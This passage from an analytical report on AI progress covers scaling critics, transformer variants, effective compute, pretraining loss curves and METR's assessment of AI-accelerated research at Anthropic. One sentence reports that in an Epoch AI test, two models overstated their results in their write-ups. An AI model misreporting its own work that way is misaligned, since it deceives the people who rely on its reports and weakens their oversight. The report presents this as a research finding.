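Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, is the best-known critic. He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that developers will not reach human-level AI "just by scaling" large language models.

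LeCun mainly argues that language is much easier to predict than the physical world. In a Seoul talk covered by 凤凰网's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he said that predicting the next word works very well for programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable. But a teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, while no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls language models "completely useless" on video and industrial sensor data.

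LeCun also argues that an agent should be able to predict the results of its actions. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) gives his definition of a world model, a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with a world model could compare possible actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks that almost no current agent can do this, which makes agents unreliable and possibly dangerous.

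Sutskever's criticism is mainly about generalisation, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, but has a less successful career than a student who did well after 100 hours. He suggests that developers add to the problem by designing reinforcement learning tasks that resemble benchmarks, so test scores rise faster than usefulness. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out", and thinks a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

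François Chollet, formerly of Google, argued in "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. A high score on a familiar task may show only that the developer used enough training data. Chollet created the ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver must work out each puzzle's rule from a few examples. In 2025 he co-founded Ndea, a company that combines neural networks with a search for short programs that explain the examples.

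Many academics share these doubts. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report it published in March 2025. According to Landymore, in *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions*, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. Most also said that neural networks would need to be combined with symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules, according to Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*. The Decoder reported that the 24 researchers who led the work listed weaknesses including long-term planning, continual learning and structured memory of past events.

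The survey is good evidence of what researchers thought in early 2025, but the question was about AGI. A person could expect scaling to fall short of AGI and still produce years of valuable progress. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. In AAAI (2025), for example, only 31% of respondents answered the questions on robots and other embodied AI, and 75% of those agreed that having a body matters for AI research.

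LeCun, Sutskever and Chollet all run companies that will be worth more if they are right. Their opponents at OpenAI and Anthropic have at least as much money at stake.

### Predictions that failed

The strongest argument against the critics is that models have repeatedly done what critics said they could not do. On a podcast in January 2022, LeCun said no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. The following year, GPT-4 could answer such questions correctly.

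Progress on ARC-AGI was slower. GPT-3 solved none of the puzzles in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024 despite a huge increase in scale. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 solved 76%, or 88% with far more compute. Chollet called this a breakthrough and released a harder version of the test in 2025. The best models at first scored a few per cent on it, but in February 2026 a version of Google's Gemini 3 scored 85% on this harder test. In March, Chollet's organisation released a third version, made of small games without instructions. The leading models at first scored below 1%, although people can solve all of the games. Scores on the earlier versions suggest that models may soon improve on this one.

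Reasoning training caused much of this progress. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of ability. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, while the best score among models without reasoning has risen by 6. In 2026, models also improved at the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index and at groundbreaking mathematics.

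Critics can reply that reasoning was the kind of new idea they had asked for, and that scaling up pretraining would not have produced it. The history of ARC-AGI supports them on this point. But reasoning models are still transformers, and developers improved them by using more compute for reinforcement learning, which is evidence against the claim that the transformer is a dead end. Models have also gained some of what advocates of symbolic AI wanted, since agents can write and run programs, and reinforcement learning uses programs to check their answers.

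These successes do not disprove LeCun's claim about the physical world, since he already accepts that language models are good at code and mathematics. Sutskever's forecast is also hard to test so soon, because he expected models to keep improving for some time before stalling. But critics have been poor at predicting which tasks models would remain unable to do.

### Changes inside the transformer

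Developers have already replaced parts of the original 2017 design. The most widespread change is the mixture of experts, which lets a model use only a small share of its parameters for each token. In most layers of DeepSeek-V3, a small network called a router picks 8 of 256 blocks of parameters, and the token passes through those 8 and one block that all tokens share. This lets a model store much more knowledge without more arithmetic per token. It doesn't change the amount of computation that attention requires or the number of layers.

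Several other designs reduce the computation that attention requires. Sliding-window attention compares each token only with the most recent few thousand. With a window of 4,096 tokens, an input of a million tokens takes about 4 billion comparisons per head, while full attention takes 500 billion. But such a layer can't directly access tokens outside the window. OpenAI used sliding windows in some layers of gpt-oss, the models it released for anyone to download in 2025.

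In sparse attention, each token attends to a selection of the earlier tokens in the input. DeepSeek's version, released in September 2025, uses a lightweight calculation to score all the earlier tokens, then applies normal attention to the 2,048 with the highest scores. The compute required for scoring still grows with the square of the input's length, but it is much less than full attention requires.

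Linear attention avoids the square altogether. It replaces the exponential score with a simple product of two vectors, φ(query) and φ(key). The network can then rearrange the sum:

Σⱼ φ(query(i)) · φ(key(j)) × value(j) = φ(query(i)) · [Σⱼ φ(key(j)) × value(j)]

The part in square brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the network can keep it as a running total of fixed size and add one term for each new token. Ten times the text therefore takes ten times the computation. But a total of fixed size can't hold every detail of a long text, and information from different tokens gets mixed together.

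State-space models also keep a fixed-size running summary. At each token, the network multiplies the old summary by one set of numbers and adds the new token multiplied by another set. In Mamba, a 2023 design by Albert Gu and Tri Dao, these numbers depend on the token, so the network can keep important information for longer and discard the rest.

Because these summaries lose details, developers usually combine them with some full attention. The Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three linear attention layers for every full one, according to Epoch AI. This cuts the quadratic part of the computation to a quarter, but that part still grows a hundredfold when the text grows tenfold. Two newer Chinese models, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash, also replace the remaining full layers with sparse ones. The Israeli company AI21 Labs combined Mamba layers with attention in Jamba 1.5 Large,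 a 2024 model with 398 billion parameters. Nvidia and IBM have since released smaller hybrids.

These changes sometimes reduce quality. MiniMax used mostly linear attention in M1, a 456-billion-parameter model released in June 2025, but went back to full attention for its next model, M2, that October. Its engineers explained that the designs that needed less computation had matched full attention on common benchmarks in small tests, but larger models using them did worse on questions that required combining several pieces of information.

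### Rival designs

Diffusion language models learn to fill in hidden tokens. To generate text, they start with a block of hidden tokens, predict all of them at once, keep the highest-confidence predictions and repeat until the block is complete. Most of these models are themselves transformers.

Diffusion can be much faster because it needs fewer passes through the network. In the earlier example of one user on one H100 chip, each pass takes about 21 milliseconds, most of which the chip spends waiting for memory. An ordinary model needs 100 passes, or 2.1 seconds, to write 100 tokens. A diffusion model that completes the same block in 10 passes takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. But the diffusion model does about ten times as much arithmetic, so its advantage shrinks when a provider serves many users together and arithmetic takes up more of the time.

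Ni and colleagues ran diffusion experiments with up to 11 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens, and found a scaling law of the same form as Chinchilla's. They applied it to LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, and calculated that the best use of the same compute would have been 15 billion parameters and 1.2 trillion tokens. Training LLaDA took 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 4,500 times less than Grok 4. Google and the start-up Inception have released fast diffusion models. In late 2025 the Chinese company Ant Group released LLaDA2.0, with 100 billion parameters, which it made by converting ordinary language models.

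LeCun's alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A JEPA model predicts a compressed description of the missing part of an image or video instead of every pixel, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as how each leaf on a tree will move. Meta trained V-JEPA 2, a version with up to 1.2 billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of recordings from robots. With this model, robot arms picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar laboratories in 65–80% of attempts.

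V-JEPA 2 is built from transformers, so LeCun's objection is mainly to what language models learn to predict. The model's results are impressive for so little robot data, but they involve short, simple actions, and nobody has shown that the method can learn to program or hold a conversation. Google DeepMind and other companies are developing world models that generate realistic video, and developers of self-driving cars use such models for training. Language models and world models may end up working together in one system.

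Other researchers are trying to give models more layers of calculation or a better memory. Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 3.5 billion parameters that can repeat the same group of layers as many times as a question needs, so it can calculate for longer without generating more text. Google's Titans (2024), whose largest version had 760 million parameters, has a memory module that changes some of its own parameters while the model reads, a small step towards learning during use. The Tiny Recursive Model (2025), made at a Samsung laboratory, has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its answer to a puzzle. It solved 45% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI and 8% in the second, but it can do only the kind of puzzle it trained on.

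The table shows how far developers have taken each design.

| Design | Example and size | Use in products |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion parameters | Standard in the leading open models |
| Linear and full attention combined | MiniMax M1, 456 billion | Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5; Claude 5 probably uses some cheaper form of attention |
| State-space and attention combined | Jamba 1.5 Large, 398 billion | Open models from AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM |
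| Diffusion language model | LLaDA2.0, 100 billion | Fast models, mainly for code |
| JEPA world model | V-JEPA 2, 1.2 billion | Research robots |
| Repeated layers | Geiping and colleagues, 3.5 billion | Research only |
| Memory that changes during use | Titans, 760 million | Research only |

Critics and developers also disagree about how large an experiment must be to show that a new design works. Sutskever says it needn't be enormous. The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 chips, and he considers the $3 billion his company has raised enough to prove its ideas. MiniMax's experience suggests that some weaknesses appear only in large models, so a design that works in a small experiment may still fail at the frontier. To find out, a developer would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a full-size run, when it could use the same chips to improve a transformer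 that already works. A better design could therefore exist for years before anyone trains it at the scale of the leading models.

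## How the limits act together, and the pace of progress since 2024

Efforts to ease the limits on AI progress draw on the same chips and money, so easing one limit often tightens another. For example, while a developer is using chips to test a new design, those chips aren't available to improve its existing models, run other experiments or serve customers.

### How compute and better methods combine

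Developers improve models by using more compute and by finding methods that need less compute for the same result. Effective compute combines the two by measuring how much compute the old methods would have needed to get the same result. If the compute in the largest training runs grows 4-fold a year and better methods make compute 3 times as useful each year, effective compute grows 4 × 3 = 12-fold a year.

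If compute growth halves to 2-fold a year, effective compute grows 2 × 3 = 6-fold a year instead of 12-fold. That is about 2.6 doublings a year instead of 3.6. Under a scaling law, each doubling of effective compute cuts the reducible loss by the same percentage, so progress slows by 28%.

The slowdown is larger if researchers need compute to find new methods. They probably need a lot, since OpenAI spent about two thirds of its 2024 compute bill on experiments and other research. In the extreme case, methods improve only as fast as compute grows, so halving the doublings of compute also halves the doublings that come from methods. The yearly gain from methods then falls from 3-fold to √3, or 1.7-fold, and effective compute grows 3.5-fold a year, half the original number of doublings.

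The table gives the yearly growth in effective compute under both assumptions, with the time it takes to grow 1,000-fold in brackets.

| Yearly growth in compute | Methods don't depend on compute | Methods depend entirely on compute |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold (recent trend) | 12-fold (2.8 years) | 12-fold (2.8 years) |
| 2.5-fold (as fast as chip sales) | 7.5-fold (3.4 years) | 5.2-fold (4.2 years) |
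| 2-fold | 6-fold (3.9 years) | 3.5-fold (5.6 years) |
| 1.3-fold (constant spending on better chips) | 3.9-fold (5.1 years) | 1.6-fold (15 years) |

The last row describes a developer whose budget has stopped growing. Its compute still rises because chips get about 30% more cost-effective each year. Progress continues at 55% of the original pace if methods don't depend on compute, but at only 19% if they depend on it entirely. The true pace probably lies between the two, because some research needs large experiments and some needs only small ones.

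### Limits that developers can and can't trade

Developers can replace some scarce inputs with others, so a shortage of text makes progress more expensive long before it stops it. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, quadrupling the compute of a balanced training run without adding text lowers its loss by about 90% as much as it would with enough text. After four such increases, or 256 times the compute, the developer gets about 70% of the full gain. Repeating and rewriting text would raise these shares, but they may also be too high, because Xu and colleagues found that scarce text hurts larger models more.

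Other inputs are useful only together. A site with 200,000 chips but only enough power for 100,000 does the work of 100,000. Power is then the binding constraint, and easing any other limit changes little. The latency wall would likewise be the binding constraint on a run that was already as fast as its design allowed. In software development the binding constraint may be human effort, since estimates by Demirer and colleagues imply that even unlimited AI-written code would raise output by only about a quarter.

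How much a limit matters also depends on the period considered. A developer can't get another gigawatt of power next month but can in two or three years, so the main limit on progress this year may matter little over five years. Money can buy chips, power, licences and expert labour, though all of these take time to get. A shortage of profitable applications doesn't directly affect a model's abilities, but it can eventually leave developers with less money for easing the limits that money can ease.

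### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

When larger pretraining runs seemed to give poor returns, as with the disappointing models of November 2024, developers could get around this limit by putting more compute into reinforcement learning and inference.

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because it had been a small part of the training bill. Suppose a developer spends $100 million on pretraining and $1 million on reinforcement learning. Ten times as much pretraining costs another $900 million, while ten times as much reinforcement learning costs another $9 million. Even if the increase in reinforcement learning helps only half as much, it gives 50 times the benefit per dollar. After two tenfold increases, however, reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, and the next tenfold increase costs another $900 million, so larger pretraining runs become worth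 considering again.

The table shows the effect in OpenAI's models by comparing their pretraining loss with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On Epoch AI's original scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The figures come from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

| Model | Released | Loss on OpenAI's code | AECI score |
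|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, so OpenAI probably built them on the same pretrained model or very similar ones. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose by less, from 130 to 133 to 140.

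GPT-4.5 was a test of what pretraining alone could still do. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found the model disappointing and took it as support for headlines declaring scaling dead. Kaplan's figures suggest instead that scaling still worked but was, for a time, a worse bargain than the approach behind o1. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, but o1 had already gained 15.5 points without any fall in loss, and GPT-4.5's final run alone cost roughly $400 million.

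OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, compared with 147 for o3 in April. That gain of three points in under four months is a rate of about 9.5 a year, below the average of 14 for reasoning models. People who expected another jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had reason to find the gain small. Progress then sped up to about 15 points a year, with GPT-5.4 Pro reaching 158.6 by March 2026.

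OpenAI had also released much of the improvement since GPT-4 before GPT-5 appeared. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's time horizons as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, a 45-fold rise in 29 months. Comparing GPT-5 only with o3 would miss most of that rise.

The shift to reinforcement learning tightened other limits, because it raised the demand for expert-written tasks and for chips to serve users.

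### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In 2026, pretraining began to improve quickly again, as shown by a chart that OpenAI published on 22 November. OpenAI had measured 13 of its models, beginning with GPT-3.5, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. It published the chart when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to go below a given loss until they can understand and monitor their models better.

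GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, which means they gave the correct next token a typical probability (a geometric mean) of 37% and 40%, respectively. OpenAI's 2026 models have losses below 0.8. The one that began producing groundbreaking mathematics has a loss of about 0.76, which corresponds to a typical probability of 47%.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the later rate and more than three years at the earlier one. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be.

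The earlier line makes progress look steadier than it was. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08, almost as much as the line gives for four years. Apart from GPT-4.5's lower figure, the loss then barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Over the same period, the length of tasks that models could do, measured by the METR time horizon, rose 90-fold, from 4 minutes to about 6 hours. Judging by pretraining alone would have missed this progress.

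#### Why the loss began to fall faster

Compute growing at a constant rate can't easily explain the faster fall, because under a scaling law each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than the one before. Compute must have grown faster, methods improved faster, or both. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automated research. It also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

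Much of this could be ordinary research arriving late. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw also argues that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could use two years of new methods and a large stock of chips at once. On this account, some of the steep fall is catching up and will end when OpenAI has used the backlog. The dates fit the explanation, but gw offers it as the hypothesis to beat and doesn't claim to have proved it.

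Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wants the same chart with training compute in place of dates, which would help separate the two causes. The faster fall would come mainly from spending if the recent models took far more compute, and from better methods if they took about the same amount.

#### How far to trust the record

OpenAI's record covers one company's code, and a model can get better at predicting code without improving equally at other text. A developer can also lower the loss by putting more code in the training mix. OpenAI says that its held-out dataset is small. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

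OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have hidden some progress after GPT-4. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 300 tokens and the new one into 270. If two models predict the whole file equally well, the one using the old tokenizer has a loss of 0.91 per token and the one using the new tokenizer 1.01, because each new token contains more text on average. Developers could avoid the problem by measuring loss per byte of text. The change can't explain the steep fall in 2026, which came long after it.

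Microsoft's figure of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base gives the measurement some outside support, since Microsoft used the same tokenizer and the same private code.

The fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 could represent a modest or a very large increase in effective compute, depending on the floor, which is the unknown loss a perfect predictor would still have. With the exponent from the corrected Chinchilla formula, the fall takes 2.8 times the effective compute if the floor is zero, 13 times if it is 0.5, and about 125 times if it is 0.65. These figures are only illustrations, because the exponent comes from different text.

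#### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The curve covers Claude models from the first onward, including three unreleased ones from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and scores well above Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model.

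Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because the companies use different data and units. Still, a second developer has found that pretraining can improve sharply, which makes a measurement error at OpenAI a less likely explanation.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, and many took far less. Renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $190 million, by the same formula that gives $0.94 billion for Grok 4's run. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, they would have reached 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026, at least 25 times as much as most of these models used. Anthropic therefore advanced the frontier without matching that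 growth. Its total compute costs are still high, because experiments and users take most of its compute.

### Whether abilities have improved faster

In April 2026, before most of the fall in OpenAI's loss, Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of AI progress. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked which best predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months. It did this for Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics index and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks.

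Three of the four measures had accelerated. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models described the data best, and the line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Another Epoch AI analysis found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024. The timing fits the move to reinforcement learning, but developers were also increasing inference compute at the same time, so Epoch AI can't separate the two effects.

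WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also has only a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a change in pace. The three measures that did accelerate focus on programming and mathematics, where programs can check the answers. The evidence for faster progress is therefore strong in those fields and weak elsewhere.

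Newer models are also harder to measure. According to Lee, METR estimated in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, four times that of GPT-5 six months earlier. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because METR had few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. Even if GPT-5's figure is exact, the time horizon could have doubled every eight months, which is slower than before, or every six weeks, which is much faster.

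In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that METR's main chart is based on only a 50% chance of success and covers only software tasks. He adds that recent gains probably owe more to tools such as code interpreters than to larger models. The 50% standard is a good reason not to read a 16-hour time horizon as the ability to replace an employee for 16 hours. It doesn't show that progress is slow, since Marcus says the 80% version has the same general shape at a lower level. If tools caused much of the gain, the case for scale would be weaker, but customers would still get more capable systems.

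A stronger objection uses data from real work. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI and Google found much shorter time horizons when their own staff used AI than benchmarks suggest. At 80% reliability, OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, would predict. These data weaken those forecasts, but they cover too short a period to show that useful ability is improving more slowly than it did in 2024. They also fit the other evidence that models do better on well-defined tests than on ordinary jobs.

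### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026" used evidence that outsiders rarely see. METR worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw data on pretraining, reinforcement learning and compute, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

The AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress in one. Allowing for weaknesses in the index, METR thought the true rate was probably about double the old one, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

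METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. It also found no significant evidence that bottlenecks in methods, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress within 12 months. METR was not confident in that conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. Its list also leaves out funding and customers, which could limit progress without appearing in research data.

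Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR could publish its conclusions freely. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes confirmation bias less likely.

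In a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says it may have overstated the acceleration because the index favours tasks with checkable answers, or because Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. It may have understated the acceleration if some growth rates have recently increased again, or if the index has lagged behind real-world effects.

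The slow start is central to a rival explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, argues that progress in OpenAI's models became about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that progress in Anthropic's did the same a year later. These were the same one-time speedup at two companies, not two speedups of the frontier. By this account, METR may have measured the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning and attributed it to AI helping with research.

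Kaplan's scores give this explanation some support. OpenAI's models gained 22 points in the 11 months from GPT-4o to o3, or about 24 a year. Anthropic's gained 10 points in the eight months from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 Sonnet, or about 15 a year. OpenAI had therefore entered a faster period that Anthropic had not yet begun. But similar changes in pace can have different causes, and METR had access to internal evidence that could distinguish them.

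The estimate also depends on which models are included. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's chart and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, Anthropic's largest class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep, also fitted well. Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could support a jump without a faster trend, but that this view is hard to maintain when unreleased models are included. The choice of index matters as well. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index has more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on difficult mathematics. If so, a developer working mainly on programming would improve faster on Anthropic's index.

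### AI as a way around the limits

If AI speeds up research, developers could use it to find better methods when chips or text run short. Some of the evidence for a speed-up comes from researchers' reports about their own work. In interviews and informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's strongest internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

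METR had already criticised such evidence. In a May 2026 review, it recommended that Anthropic survey more people, frame its questions differently and offer more detailed answer options. In July, METR added that most benchmarks of AI research lack a good human comparison and contain problems much simpler than improving a frontier training method. Programmers in METR's first trial had believed AI made them faster when it had slowed them down.

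Counts of output have similar problems. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because the figure measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55% of research work and doesn't change the rest, the whole takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 = 0.50 of the original time, so research goes only twice as fast. Even if AI did that 55% instantly, research would go only 2.2 times as fast. The remaining 45% might include waiting for experiments to finish, so faster coding alone would soon stop helping much.

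In the simple model of effective compute, doubling the pace means twice as many doublings a year, which would turn 12-fold annual growth into 144-fold growth. If compute still grew 4-fold a year, methods would have to improve 36-fold instead of 3-fold, which is more than three times as many doublings. This is a rough guide to METR's result, because benchmark points may not rise in step with effective compute. It suggests that doubling the pace without faster compute growth would need a very large change in research, or gains such as those from a one-time move to reinforcement learning.

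AI is still much weaker when it works alone. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI had models try to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and that both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

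Epoch AI's test and METR's study are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and McCandlish summarised METR's view as saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. A person who chooses the ideas can use an agent to write code and run experiments, even if the agent would choose ideas badly by itself. Epoch AI also tested only one problem, so its result gives little idea of how often models would succeed on others.

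Pachocki thinks a sudden improvement is possible as soon as 2027. He compares pretraining research with mathematics, where OpenAI's models produced many important results soon after their loss reached about 0.76. Deep learning researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years, so a model that generated and tested many ideas might find some that they missed. But he acknowledges that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does. A mathematician can check a proof with little compute, whereas a training method that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

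Whether AI could make up for slower growth in compute depends on how much progress in methods relies on compute for experiments. Suppose AI raises the yearly gain from methods to 36-fold and compute growth then halves to 2-fold. If progress in methods doesn't depend on compute, effective compute grows 2 × 36 = 72-fold a year, six times the original 12-fold rate. If it depends entirely on compute, the gain from methods falls to √36, or 6-fold, and effective compute grows 2 × 6 = 12-fold a year, the same as before AI began to help.
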